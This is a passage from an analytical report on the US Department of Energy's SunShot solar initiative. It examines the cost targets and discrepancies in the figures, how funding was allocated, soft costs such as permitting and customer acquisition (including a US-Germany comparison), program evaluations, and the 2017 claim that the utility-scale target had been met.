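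DOE became less confident in the 25% requirement over time. Its 2012 *Vision Study* said only that efficiencies above 25% "may be required". Midway through the program, *On the Path to SunShot* (Woodhouse, Jones-Albertus and colleagues, 2016) described many combinations of price, efficiency, aging and lifetime that would reach the goal. It said high efficiency was important but probably not enough on its own, and that reliability might matter as much. The target for the whole plant hardly changed over those years, which is a good reason to hold a program to its overall target and treat the technical requirements as provisional.

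### Where the numbers disagree

DOE equated a dollar per watt with 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the text of the white paper, but the paper's cost table gives 3.8 cents, a difference too large to be due to rounding.

The reason is probably sunshine, though this is an inference. A note to the table gives capacity factors of 26% for 2010 and 28% for 2016 but none for the target, though what DOE assumed can be worked out from the other numbers. In 2016, a module costing $1.05 per watt adds 3.7 cents to each kilowatt-hour, so at a capacity factor of 28% the owner pays about 8.6% of the module's price every year. At the target, a module costing 50 cents per watt adds 1.8 cents, which at 28% comes to 8.8% a year, the same within rounding. So the 3.8 cents is very likely for a plant with a capacity factor of 28%, in a sunny place and with modules that follow the sun. At a capacity factor of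 18% to 21%, it would be 5 to 6 cents.

Later work fits this explanation. Woodhouse and colleagues give yearly outputs of 1,120 to 2,380 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt across the contiguous United States, or capacity factors of 13% to 27%, depending on location and mounting. They describe the goal as 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in moderate sunlight and convert it to $1.10 per watt for modules at a fixed tilt. Lushetsky gave a third figure, 4.5 cents, on a slide about the sunniest places. A similar chart in the white paper is for fixed modules in Phoenix, so his figure may also be for a sunny site without tracking.

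Each of these figures can be correct for some plant, but 3.8 cents is well below the average wholesale price of 5.72 cents, and 6 cents is slightly above it. DOE could therefore claim that solar would compete "nearly everywhere" only if it specified how much sunshine and what type of mounting it assumed. The *Vision Study* notes in a footnote that the official target of one dollar per watt was for plants with fixed modules, although the study modeled plants with tracking at the same price. Tracking costs extra and produces more electricity, so the model probably made solar look somewhat better than the official target would.

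The starting figure also varied between documents. The white paper gives $3.40 per watt for 2010. *SunShot program earmarks $170M for PV projects* (2011) reports that DOE gave a range of $3.40 to $3.80 in an April 2011 funding call. DOE's slides from early 2012, *Revitalizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies*, give $3.80 on one page and roughly $4 on another. The entire increase from $3.40 to $3.80 is in the balance of system, which rose from $1.48 to $1.88, while the module and power electronics costs stayed the same.

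Reaching a dollar per watt requires a cut of 71% from $3.40, 74% from $3.80 or 75% from $4, so the change in starting price hardly affects the total cut. It matters more to the people working on the balance of system, who now had to cut costs by 79% instead of 73% to reach the same 40 cents. If they succeeded, they would also get credit for a bigger improvement.

DOE's forecasts of what would happen without SunShot vary more. The white paper gives $2.20 per watt by 2016, yet the reference case in the *Vision Study*, published two years later, gives $2.51 by 2020. The study also describes an "evolutionary" path of aggressive but gradual improvement to existing technology, on which DOE expected large plants to reach $1.70 to $1.90 by 2020. Depending on the forecast, SunShot had to deliver an additional cut of between $0.70 and $1.51 per watt.

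Module prices fell much faster than DOE had forecast. It had expected silicon modules to cost $1.05 per watt in 2016 and doubted that silicon could ever reach 50 cents. By the last quarter of 2011, the average spot price was $1.03, according to DOE, and Chu reported 83 cents for April 2012. Spot prices can fall below what manufacturers need to stay in business, so these figures don't prove that production costs had fallen as far. Even so, anyone who judged SunShot against the 2010 forecast would have credited it with a large success before most of its research had produced results.

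### The move from 2017 to 2020

The white paper sets a deadline of 2017, but when DOE launched the initiative in February 2011, it promised competitive solar power "before the end of the decade" in a press release reprinted by ENEWSPF (2011).

Minh Le, a former director of the solar office, said in an interview, VX News' *SunShot Success*, that his department had aimed for a dollar per watt by 2017 but relaxed the goal to 2020 after industry leaders told them they were crazy. The Department of Energy's 2012 article *SunShot Grand Challenge* also mentions doubters "even within the industry" at the time of the launch, but not a change of date. Le was speaking in late 2017, after DOE had declared success, and he called the original goal "very prescient". His account needs some caution, because people who have just succeeded tend to exaggerate how unlikely success had seemed.

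The two deadlines were also for different achievements. By 2017, DOE staff wanted all the main components and installation methods demonstrated in systems of at least 5 megawatts, and the first production orders placed for equipment that could deliver a dollar per watt. One or two small plants could have met that goal. The later target was for the price of a typical large plant in 2020, and a dollar per watt in 2020 was already an assumption in the model behind the 14%. Some of the three extra years may therefore be the time needed to get from a first demonstration to an ordinary market price.

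## How the target organized SunShot's funding

In early 2012 the Department of Energy (DOE) summed up its spending plan for SunShot in a chart titled "SunShot Funding Philosophy". The chart starts with the 2010 price of a solar system and ends with DOE's target of $1.50 per watt. In between, DOE listed each funding program under the part of the price it was supposed to cut. The $1.50 target was for home systems, so the chart doesn't describe large plants, which had a target of $1 per watt.

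| Part of the price | 2010 ($ per watt) | Target | Cut | Some of the programs listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft costs | 2.69 | 0.65 | 2.04 | Rooftop Solar Challenge, Solar Forecasting |
| Module | 2.15 | 0.54 | 1.61 | F-PACE, Next Generation PV, Regional Testing Centers |
| Power electronics | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 | Solar ADEPT |
| Other hardware | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.27 | High Penetration PV, "Extreme" balance of system |
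| Total (rounded) | 5.71 | 1.50 | 4.21 | |

DOE expected 59 cents of the module's cut to come from higher efficiency and $1.02 from cheaper manufacturing.

A chart like this makes it easy to spot a cost that no program is working on. It is less useful for judging the programs, because DOE set a reduction for each part of the price, not for each program. Seven programs shared the $2.04 cut in soft costs. If soft costs had fallen by only a dollar, nobody could have said which of the seven was behind.

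DOE didn't divide its money in proportion to these cuts either. In September 2011 it awarded more than $145 million to 69 projects, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE SunShot Initiative Accelerates Development of Cost-Competitive Solar Technologies*. Soft costs made up 48% of the cut on the chart but got 9% of that money, while power electronics and other hardware made up 14% of the cut and got 47%. Only module research got a share close to its share of the cut, with 40% of the money and 38% of the cut.

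This isn't necessarily a mistake. Soft costs are a much smaller part of the price of a large plant, and these awards were only one batch. Software for permit offices probably also costs less to develop than a new kind of inverter.

DOE made a similar chart for concentrating solar power, but in cents per kilowatt-hour. The chart showed the cost falling from 21 cents to 6. DOE expected 7 cents of the cut to come from the field of mirrors, 4 from heat storage, and 2 each from the receiver that collects the heat and the power plant that uses it.

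### Choosing a form of management

In the 2010 white paper, the Department of Energy considered four models for running the program. One was Sematech, the chip makers' consortium, which industry and the Pentagon's research agency had funded together. Sematech had a clean room working within 32 weeks and concentrated on problems its members had in common. Its members competed on chip design, so they could share what they learned about manufacturing equipment. Solar manufacturers told the department that this might not work for them, because materials and manufacturing were their main trade secrets.

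DOE also looked at Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small aircraft design group that built a prototype jet fighter in 143 days. Its success depended on extraordinary leaders, and the model might require an exclusive deal with one company. DOE's research hubs, which bring scientists and companies together around a topic, would have been quick to set up, but DOE didn't manage them to meet "hard price/performance targets by a date certain". In the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves kept creative scientists focused on a practical problem, but he didn't have to produce anything that customers would buy, and the government paid all the costs.

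For SunShot as a whole, DOE kept an ordinary program office that awarded money by competition, rather than adopting any of these models. It added a management team and an advisory board that included Arun Majumdar, the director of ARPA-E. At first it divided the work in nearly the same way as the component targets: modules and other converters, power electronics and grid integration, and balance of system.

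SunShot used the Sematech model for manufacturing, despite worries about trade secrets. In April 2011 it committed $112.5 million over five years to manufacturing research, as *SunShot program earmarks $170M for PV projects* reports. Of this, $62.5 million went to a consortium managed by Sematech, to help companies commercialize thin-film modules made from copper, indium, gallium and selenium (CIGS).

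### The five subprograms

By 2014 the solar office had five subprograms, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Tackling Challenges in Solar* (2014) describes:

- Photovoltaics funded research on cells and modules. Its targets were 50 cents per watt for modules, as in the white paper, and an efficiency of 20%, down from the white paper's 25%. Its active projects were worth nearly $200 million, about half of it for research at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.
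- Concentrating solar power funded work on mirrors, receivers and heat storage, which lets a plant keep running after sunset.
- Systems integration dealt with connecting large amounts of solar power to the grid safely and reliably.
- Soft costs covered permits, training, finance and sales.
- Technology to market helped companies turn prototypes into products and build factories.

Some of these categories are technologies, while soft costs are part of the price and technology to market is a stage of development. The categories therefore overlap. For example, a small company with a cheaper inverter could fit under either systems integration or technology to market.

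To design a new call for proposals, staff from all the subprograms suggested topics, debated them and tested them with industry experts at workshops. They then had to justify the call under five criteria used across DOE's renewables office. The problem had to be important, and the money had to make a difference beyond what private investors and other funders were doing. The call also had to be open to new ideas and new applicants, promise lasting economic benefits, and be an appropriate role for government. The criteria didn't include the target in cents per watt, which DOE considered later, when it chose among applications based on outside reviews, their fit with SunShot's goals and the money available. In fiscal 2013, companies and national laboratories each got 37% of the funding and universities got 23%.

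### Three calls for proposals

DOE ran the Foundational Program to Advance Cell Efficiency (F-PACE) jointly with the National Science Foundation, aiming to close the efficiency gap between the best laboratory cells and those coming off production lines. In April 2011, DOE offered $39 million for work on commercial or nearly commercial materials. On September 1, it announced 18 awards totaling $35.8 million for three-year projects.

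The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Foundational Program to Advance Cell Efficiency Round 1* summarizes all 18 projects. Nine summaries give an aim in dollars per watt, one gives a cost per kilowatt-hour, and eight give neither. Colorado State University, which received $1.5 million, planned to make cadmium telluride cells about 30% more efficient without increasing manufacturing costs. A module that cost 75 cents per watt would then cost 75 / 1.3 = 58 cents per watt. The university counted on modest savings in production and progress elsewhere to reach the 50-cent target.

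The eight projects without a cost figure had physical goals. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wanted to raise the voltage of cadmium telluride cells from 0.84 volts to more than 1 volt. If the current stayed the same, the cells would produce 19% more power, and the cost of a module would fall from 75 to 63 cents per watt. A physical goal is often better for a laboratory, because researchers can measure the voltage of a single cell but can only estimate what a factory would charge for modules made from it.

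Other projects were less closely tied to the target. The University of Delaware received $960,000 to find out how sodium improves CIGS cells. The project summary says this knowledge is needed to reach 50 cents per watt. That may be true, but almost any solar cell researcher could make the same claim. DOE offered another $12 million for a second round, according to pv magazine's *US makes $12m available for solar cell research* (2013).

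The SunShot Incubator funded small companies. *Photovoltaics*, a June 2011 fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy, describes two tiers. Tier 1 covered development from a laboratory demonstration to a full-scale prototype, and Tier 2 covered development from a prototype to pilot production and then full-scale manufacturing. Any technology could qualify if it substantially helped bring the cost of utility-scale solar down to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Four projects shared $5.8 million in September 2011. According to Power Systems Design, the ninth round gave 20 companies more than $14 million for work that included software to measure the risk of solar investments.

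DOE judged the Incubator partly by how much private money its companies raised afterwards. DOE's *The SunShot Story* (2016) reports more than $22 for every public dollar. The ratio was already about 22 in 2011, when companies that had received $60 million in awards since 2007 had raised $1.3 billion in private investment. Neither figure shows how much the companies would have raised without DOE, or whether their products made solar power cheaper.

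ARPA-E ran Solar ADEPT, a $14.7 million program for power electronics. ARPA-E's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2012), a report to Congress, says the program could cut the cost of power conversion by up to 50% for utilities and 80% for homeowners. A 50% cut would bring the cost of a large plant's power electronics from 22 cents per watt to 11, close to the 10-cent target. For a home system, an 80% cut would bring the cost from the 42 cents on DOE's chart to about 8, below the 12-cent target.

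Here too, the individual projects had engineering goals. Ideal Power Converters, a company in Austin, received $2.5 million to make the electronics for commercial buildings 98% lighter, which would save on materials, shipping and installation. Rutgers University received $897,955 to develop a high-voltage silicon carbide switch for utility-scale inverters. ARPA-E's *First In-Class Demonstration of a Completely New Type of SiC Bipolar Switch* describes the project.

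Winners of SunShot funding competitions had to agree with the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) on objectives, milestones and a budget before they received any money. DOE staff then followed each project until it ended. DOE's description of this process doesn't include a rule for stopping a project that misses its milestones. Outside reviewers also scored 251 projects in May 2014, according to DOE's *2014 SunShot Initiative Peer Review Report*. A funder who wants to be able to stop a weak project should write the condition for stopping it into the award, because it is much harder to agree on one after the work has fallen behind.

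### Requests and appropriations

DOE announced $27 million in awards when it launched SunShot. Chu asked Congress for $425 million for fiscal 2012, but SunShot never seems to have spent that much in a year. By 2014 DOE counted nearly $900 million in SunShot investments over three years, or about $300 million a year.

Charles Gay, who directed the solar office from 2016 to 2019, gave later figures to a House committee. Gay (2020), in *Written Testimony*, lists these amounts in millions of dollars:

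| Subprogram | 2016 enacted | 2017 enacted | 2018 requested | 2018 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaics | 53.2 | 64.0 | 43.7 | 70.0 |
| Concentrating solar power | 48.4 | 55.0 | 8.0 | 55.0 |
| Systems integration | 52.4 | 57.0 | 18.0 | 71.2 |
| Soft costs | 34.9 | 15.0 | 0 | 11.0 |
| Technology to market (manufacturing in 2018) | 43.5 | 16.6 | 0 | 34.4 |
| Laboratory site costs | 9.2 | – | – | – |
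| Total | 241.6 | 207.6 | 69.7 | 241.6 |

For fiscal 2018 the administration asked for about a third of what Congress had provided the year before, and nothing for soft costs. Congress restored the total to its 2016 level, but the final budget came in March 2018, almost six months into the fiscal year. Until then, the solar office had to plan for a budget anywhere from $70 million to $168 million, and the renewables office considered cutting its staff from about 625 to 450.

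An appropriation didn't guarantee that a call for proposals would go ahead either. In 2018 the solar office offered $46 million for about 14 projects on solar power and the grid, and received more than 90 applications. In late August, after reviewers had met to assess them, the acting head of the renewables office had the competition canceled and reissued with new wording. This is the account of Gay, who opposed the decision, but the applicants did have to start again.

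### What the target changed

Much of the portfolio was older than the target. DOE had funded solar research since 1978, and the Incubator expanded a 2007 program, which had mostly supported module technology, to include power electronics, balance of system and concentrating solar power. F-PACE and Solar ADEPT were new in 2011, though DOE had worked on cell efficiency for decades. DOE's justification for its spending changed more than the portfolio did, since projects as different as a permit database and a solar cell now had the same official purpose.

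The target allowed research that would pay off only after 2020. In September 2011, DOE gave $22.2 million to 23 Next Generation PV projects. It justified the program by arguing that solar power could eventually cost even less than a dollar per watt.

Reliability was harder to fit into a target measured in dollars per watt. Suppose a better seal adds 5 cents per watt to a plant that costs a dollar per watt, and makes it last 30 years instead of 20. The seal raises the cost per watt, but with the interest rate, sunshine and operating costs from the earlier example, it lowers the cost of electricity from 6.6 to 6.0 cents per kilowatt-hour. DOE's funding chart has no entry for a longer plant life, and it lists the Regional Testing Centers, which test how modules perform, under manufacturing.

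The U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) 2014 portfolio has a section on the reliability of solar plants under systems integration, but none under photovoltaics. The 2018 portfolio has a separate heading for reliability and aging under photovoltaics (U.S. Department of Energy, 2018). By then DOE stated its main goals in cents per kilowatt-hour, a measure that falls when a solar plant lasts longer.

Changing the unit doesn't solve the problem for grid integration, because many of the benefits go to the utility and its other customers. In Hawaii, a SunShot project tested advanced inverters that help the grid withstand electrical disturbances. Hawaiian Electric then cleared its backlog and connected more than 2,500 solar systems. Such inverters may cost more than ordinary ones, and neither dollars per watt nor the LCOE measures their benefit to the grid.

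The U.S. Department of Energy described its grid integration work as cost reduction. Its funding chart listed High Penetration PV under hardware and Solar Forecasting under soft costs, and its 2012 web page *Solar Program* has the heading "Reducing Solar Grid Integration Costs". Grid integration had no cost target of its own, but Congress funded it anyway, and by fiscal 2018 systems integration was the largest of the five subprograms.

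## Soft costs: permits, sales, installation and finance as research problems

On DOE's funding chart, soft costs made up 47% of the 2010 price of a home solar system, and modules made up 38%. Module prices then fell steeply. If modules had fallen from $2.15 per watt to 39 cents and nothing else had changed, the system would have cost $3.95 per watt instead of $5.71. Soft costs would have risen to 68% of the price, even though permits and sales cost no more than before. The soft-cost share can therefore grow even when soft costs don't, but as it grows, cheaper modules can save a homeowner less and less.

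DOE could fund a laboratory to improve hardware and hope that manufacturers would sell the result everywhere. But permits, sales visits and roof work happen one house at a time, and DOE first had to find out what each cost.

### What counts as a soft cost

Kim, Cibie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Solar*, reproduce a breakdown from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), which modeled the price of a typical home system in early 2023:

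| Part of the price | $ per watt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Module | 0.39 | 12% |
| Inverter | 0.36 | 11% |
| Mounting hardware | 0.28 | 9% |
| Wiring and other electrical hardware | 0.32 | 10% |
| Fieldwork | 0.21 | 7% |
| Office work | 0.89 | 28% |
| Other | 0.71 | 22% |
| Total (rounded) | 3.15 | |

The last three items are soft costs, which total $1.80 per watt, or 57% of the price. "Other" includes permits, inspections, grid connection, sales tax, overhead and profit. Office work, which presumably includes sales and system design, costs more than the module and inverter together, while the crew on the roof costs only 21 cents per watt.

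Other sources give different shares. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Slashing Red Tape To Speed Solar Deployment for Homes and Businesses* says that soft costs make up as much as 64% of the price. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025) puts soft costs and "other balance of system" together at roughly 80% of the 2024 price. The lab's researchers subtract the going price of a module and an inverter from the recorded price of a system and count everything left over, including the mounting hardware and wiring. The same subtraction on NREL's breakdown gives 76%, so most of the difference between 57% and 80% comes from how the sources define soft costs.

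### How researchers measured soft costs

Nobody publishes a price for filling in a permit application, so DOE paid researchers to survey installers. The first survey collected 2010 spending and labor hours from 87 companies, according to *Benchmarking Non-Hardware Balance of System (Soft) Costs for U.S. Photovoltaic Systems*, a summary by SEIA, the solar industry's trade association. The survey covered customer acquisition, permits and grid connection, installation labor, and the installer's work in arranging finance. A second survey ran from September 2012 to May 2013, and its report added an analysis of financing costs, overhead and profit (SEIA's *NREL Report Provides Most Granular View of Soft Costs to Date*).

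Researchers can turn the answers into dollars per watt in two ways. If a company spends $30,000 on advertising and installs 150 kilowatts in a year, advertising costs it 20 cents per watt. If its staff spend 20 hours on the paperwork for a 5-kilowatt system, at $30 an hour, the paperwork costs 12 cents per watt.

Surveys depend on installers understanding the questions and knowing how their employees spend their time. When researchers surveyed German installers in early 2012, the reported installation times were surprisingly low, probably because some companies had misunderstood the term "man-hours". The researchers had to run a second survey on that question alone. The Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, avoided this problem with a time-and-motion study of home installations in the United States and Germany, in which observers watched crews and timed each task.

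### The comparison with Germany

The German surveys were part of the most informative study of American soft costs. In *An Analysis of Residential PV System Price Differences*, Seel, Barbose and Wiser (2014) asked why the median price of a home system in 2012 was $5.29 per watt in the United States but $2.59 in Germany. Prices in the two countries had been about the same in 2005. By 2012 modules were a global commodity that installers in both countries could buy at similar prices, so module prices could not explain the gap.

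The three researchers, who worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, sent their first survey to more than 300 German installers. Only 24 replied, but those companies had installed 2,056 home systems in 2011. The second survey had 41 respondents. Their American data came from the earlier survey of installers and a database covering 70% of the country's solar capacity. They left out about 20,000 systems whose recorded price was probably an appraisal rather than a sale price, because companies that both install and finance a system often report its estimated value.

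Seel and colleagues then built up the cost of a system in each country, item by item. For 2011, the average price was $6.19 per watt in the United States and $3.00 in Germany:

| Source of the difference | $ per watt |
|---|---|
| Module | 0.01 |
| Inverter | 0.22 |
| Other hardware | 0.24 |
| Installation labor | 0.36 |
| Finding customers and designing systems | 0.62 |
| Labor for permits, inspection, grid connection and incentives | 0.12 |
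| Permit fees | 0.09 |
| Sales tax | 0.21 |
| Overhead, profit and everything else | 1.32 |
| Total | 3.19 |

Soft costs account for $2.72 of the difference, or 85%. American crews and electricians needed 75 hours of labor per system, compared with 39 hours in Germany. One possible reason is that German installers rarely had to drill through the roof. Americans also spent 22.6 hours per system on permits, grid connection and incentive applications. Germans spent 5.2 hours, and their home systems needed no local permit or inspection.

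German prices were lower even though office labor cost more there. A German company paid about $53 an hour for sales staff and $42 for administrators, including taxes and benefits, compared with $32 and $20 in the United States. But German installers turned 40% of their sales leads into contracts, against 30% for Americans, and often found customers by word of mouth. One German household in 32 already had solar panels, compared with one in 323 in the United States.

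The last item in the table, overhead and profit, is the weakest. German installers reported 29 cents per watt. The researchers had no such data for American companies, so they subtracted all the known costs from the price, which left $1.61. That remainder also includes every error in the other items. The difference between the two figures makes up 41% of the price gap. Permitting, including fees, makes up only 7%, so a program that copied German permitting perfectly would have directly saved about 21 cents per watt.

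Seel and colleagues suggest that public policy explains part of the rest. German utilities had to buy solar power at a fixed price, which the government regularly lowered for new systems, so installers had to cut their own prices to keep offering customers a good return. The main American subsidy stayed at 30% of the price, so American installers may have charged what a system was worth to the customer rather than what it cost to install. The researchers didn't test this, and their comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of policy from that of other differences, such as Germany's larger solar market. They calculated that market size explained only 35% of the gap.

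### Paying local governments to simplify permits

DOE's first remedy was the Rooftop Solar Challenge, a $12 million program for teams of local and state officials, utilities and others. The first round supported 22 regional teams for a year. According to DOE's *Rooftop Solar Challenge*, the teams cut permitting time by 40% and permitting costs by 12% in areas with more than 47 million people.

The savings look smaller in dollars per watt. In the German comparison, permits, inspection, grid connection and incentive applications cost American installers about 24 cents per watt. A 12% cut in those costs would save about 3 cents per watt on a system that cost more than $6 per watt. DOE's figures also lack a comparison group, and officials elsewhere were changing the rules too. Vermont, Colorado and California, for example, passed laws limiting permit fees.

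In a second round, DOE funded eight teams. A team in the Pacific Northwest helped Oregon put its tax credit application online, which saved installers an average of two hours per system (the U.S. Department of Energy's *Challenge Accepted*). At the $20 an hour that Seel and colleagues used for American administrative staff, those two hours are worth $40, or less than a cent per watt on a 5-kilowatt system. DOE also ran a contest, the Race to 7-Day Solar, which set a target in days rather than dollars for the time from permit to working system. Three teams won $100,000 each in 2016 for reaching a milestone (the U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Prize*).

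### SolSmart

In 2016 DOE began funding SolSmart, which gives towns free technical help and awards them bronze, silver or gold status for being friendly to solar. Towns choose from a long list of actions, such as posting a permit checklist online, changing zoning rules or training inspectors. DOE awarded at least $13 million for the program in 2016 and another $10 million in 2022, according to its *SolSmart Funding Program*.

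Of these programs, SolSmart has been evaluated most rigorously. *Encouraging voluntary government action via a solar-friendly designation program* (Gao, Canfield and colleagues, 2022) paired 76 SolSmart towns with 76 that had not joined, matching them on 15 characteristics, including income, home values, electricity prices, the number of installers and whether the town had a climate plan. It then compared how the two groups changed after the SolSmart towns received their awards. If soft costs fell by 10% in SolSmart towns and by 8% in the others, for instance, the program would get credit for 2 percentage points.

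After joining SolSmart, towns added an estimated 18% to 19% more solar capacity per month than they would have otherwise. The number of installations rose by 9% to 17%, though this result is less certain. The study found no clear effect on soft costs, although a modest one is possible. The best estimate was a 4% reduction, with a margin of error running from a reduction of about 9% to an increase of about 1%. Most towns had only a year or two of data after joining, and the researchers had to estimate soft costs by subtracting national hardware prices from each system's price.

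The comparison group affected what people believed about the program. In a survey by the same researchers, 42% of officials in SolSmart towns thought the program had reduced installation costs at least moderately, while most installers had never heard of it. An earlier evaluation, which SolSmart commissioned from the same four universities, put the increase in capacity at 67% (Misbrener, 2021, *Report finds SolSmart communities increased solar capacity by 67% per month*). The estimate published a year later was less than a third of that.

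### Automatic permits with SolarAPP+

NREL and its partners developed SolarAPP+, an online tool that checks a proposed home system against the building code and issues a permit instantly if the system complies. In NREL's early review, towns using the tool took a median of nine business days to review an ordinary application and zero days to review one submitted through SolarAPP+.

Later reviews measured the time from application to final inspection. NREL found that SolarAPP+ projects in 2022 finished 13 business days sooner than others and failed inspection about 29% less often. In 2023 the difference was 14.5 days, and NREL estimated that the tool saved local governments about 15,400 hours of staff time that year.

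These reviews compare the tool's permits with ordinary permits in the same towns, which removes differences between towns. But installers decide which projects to submit through the tool, and it approves only systems that fit its rules. Simple projects with experienced installers would probably have moved faster anyway. This selection can hardly explain the fall in permit review time from nine days to none, though it might explain some of the improvement in inspections. NREL was also evaluating a tool it had helped build, and its main results measure days and staff hours, not the price homeowners pay.

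Local governments still had to choose to adopt the tool. The U.S. Department of Energy offered them $15,000 prizes for doing so, and dozens now use it. Even in participating places, it handled only about 43% of permits in 2023.

### Finance

Finance is harder to evaluate, because the price per watt includes only some of its cost. A homeowner who borrows often pays a "dealer fee", which the installer adds to the price of the system, commonly in exchange for a lower interest rate. A loan without this fee may cost the household just as much, but the interest isn't included in the price per watt.

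Fees on solar loans have become a substantial expense. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that in 2024 the median system bought with a loan cost $4.70 per watt, compared with $3.50 for one bought with cash. The gap of $1.20 was double the 60 cents of 2017. Not all of it comes from fees, since borrowers may also buy different systems or use different installers.

DOE included finance in the Rooftop Solar Challenge and in its installer surveys, but the results it published for the Challenge concern permits. Companies found their own way to spare households the upfront cost, though someone still has to finance the system. They own the panels and either lease them to the household or sell it the electricity. This arrangement covered 26% of new home systems in 2023 and 43% in 2024. The evidence on finance covers market prices and doesn't show that any DOE program lowered them.

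### Why hardware was easier to improve

A better permit form helps only in the town that uses it, whereas a better solar cell can go into every module a factory makes. The United States has more than 18,000 local jurisdictions with their own solar permit rules, and more than 5,000 utilities with rules for grid connection. DOE has no authority over these permits. It can offer money, software, advice and awards, but local officials decide what to do with them. Even state law has limited force. Gao and colleagues note that Californian towns adopted simpler procedures unevenly after the state required them.

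Finding customers is also poorly suited to laboratory research. An installer that loses seven sales out of ten has to recover the cost of pursuing all ten from the three households that buy. Better advertising may help one company win customers from another without lowering the industry's total spending on sales.

Installers also have few ways to learn from one another. The median company in the American survey installed only 30 home systems a year, and a company that finds a faster way to work has little reason to tell its competitors. In 2024 the 100 largest installers' median prices ranged from $2.70 to $6.50 per watt, excluding a few outliers. Some of that spread reflects differences in houses, local markets and price reporting, but it is far wider than buyers would accept for a standard module.

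Permits may also raise prices by more than their direct cost. Gao and colleagues cite studies in which prices were 27 to 77 cents per watt lower in Californian towns with the best procedures than in those with the worst, and 64 to 93 cents lower in a national sample. These differences exceed the 24 cents per watt that installers reported spending on permits and related paperwork. Slow permits might raise other costs, for example by tying up money or making customers give up. But towns with good procedures may also have more competition or more experienced installers. Such differences seem to explain a good part of the gap, because SolSmart's effect, measured against a matched comparison group, was much smaller.

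### Where soft costs did fall

Soft costs can fall quickly, as they did in Germany. Module prices hardly moved between 2005 and 2008, yet the price of a German home system fell from about $8.60 per watt in 2005 to $4.82 in 2009, while American prices fell only to $8.03. Prices have fallen further in Australia. Boston University (2025) found that Australians pay an average of 82 cents per watt for a 10-kilowatt home system, about a third of the $2.53 paid in the United States.

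*Social Learning and Solar Photovoltaic Adoption* also provides experimental evidence from the United States. In the campaigns it studied, a town picked one installer that offered a group price, and volunteers told their neighbors about it. A campaign led to 37 additional installations per town and lowered prices. The study found no sign that the campaigns merely brought forward later purchases, but also no lasting effect once they ended. These campaigns target the cost of finding customers, the largest soft cost that Seel and colleagues could identify separately.

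The price of an American home system has also fallen by 10 to 20 cents per watt per year since 2014, after inflation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mainly because soft costs and the cost of balance-of-system hardware fell. Part of this improvement came from more efficient modules, whose median efficiency was about 21% in 2024. The median home system also grew from about 5 kilowatts in 2011 to 7.2 in 2024. If sales and paperwork cost $1,000 per house, that growth alone cuts their cost from 20 cents per watt to 14. Soft costs per watt can therefore fall even if the work itself gets no easier.

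### Home solar prices today

Adjusted by the consumer price index, SunShot's $1.50 target for home systems comes to about $2.16 in 2024, $2.20 in 2025 and roughly $2.30 in mid-2026. How far prices are from the target depends heavily on whose prices one uses:

| Price | $ per watt | Target in that year's dollars | Above target by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded median, 2024 | 4.00 | 2.16 | 85% |
| Recorded median, cash purchases only, 2024 | 3.50 | 2.16 | 62% |
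| Median online quote, first half of 2025 | 2.48 | 2.20 | 13% |
| Modeled national average, second quarter of 2026 | 3.36 | 2.30 | 46% |

The first two prices are from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and cover only household-owned systems. They sometimes include other work, such as roof repairs. The third is from EnergySage, a website where installers compete for customers who are already comparing offers, so it probably understates what most people pay. The last is from SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), which models prices from component costs and interviews with companies.

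The laboratory's 2024 figure of roughly 80%, which covers soft costs and other balance-of-system costs, is the most recent share based on recorded prices. Subtracting about 60 cents per watt for mounting hardware and wiring, as in NREL's breakdown, leaves soft costs at around 65%. By mid-2026 a module for a home or business cost 37 cents per watt, according to SEIA. Even if modules were free, the modeled home system would cost $2.99 per watt, well above the target.

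## Checking the claim that the target was met in 2017

In 2017, the Department of Energy (DOE) declared that the target for large solar plants had been met, but the cost of home solar is still well above its target. DOE's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) puts the "average price of utility-scale solar" at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. This figure is the modeled cost of electricity from a hypothetical plant rather than an average of actual prices.

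### What the laboratory calculated

The model belongs to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Fu, Feldman and colleagues (2017), in *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmark*, added up what a builder would pay for parts, labor, permits, land, taxes and overhead in the first quarter of 2017, plus an ordinary profit. They then calculated the cost of the electricity, using these assumptions:

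| Item | Assumption behind the 6 cents |
|---|---|
| Size | 100 megawatts |
| Modules | Silicon, 17.5% efficient, at 35 cents per watt (the spot price in March 2017) |
| Mounting | Trackers that turn the modules to follow the sun |
| Labor | Non-union |
| Installed cost | $1.11 per watt DC, or $1.44 per watt AC |
| Sunlight | Kansas City, Missouri |
| Plant life | 30 years, with output falling 0.75% a year |
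| Upkeep | $18.50 per kilowatt per year, plus new inverters after 15 years |
| Finance | 40% debt at 4.5% interest; owners earn 6.3% a year after inflation |
| Subsidies | None |
| Result | 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2017 dollars |

The installed cost is a national average, weighted by each state's solar capacity, so only the sunlight comes from Kansas City. The same plant would produce electricity for 4.4 cents with sunlight from Phoenix and 6.1 cents with sunlight from New York City. Becca Jones-Albertus, SunShot's acting deputy director, defended the choice of Kansas City in Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot’s $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar*. She argued that DOE wanted solar to be affordable for all Americans, so reaching 6 cents in an average climate meant more than reaching it in a sunny one. DOE had already used Kansas City as its national average in 2016,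 so it didn't pick the city to fit the result.

The 5.6 cents is also a price that rises over time. Fu and colleagues calculated a "real" LCOE, which means the owner charges 5.6 cents in the first year and then raises the price with inflation, assumed to be 2.5% a year, for 30 years. This is a common convention, but many people would take "6 cents" to mean a flat price. Fu and colleagues give both versions for 12 places, and the flat price is about 28% higher in each. At that ratio, the flat price for Kansas City would be about 7.2 cents.

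### Which dollars and which plant

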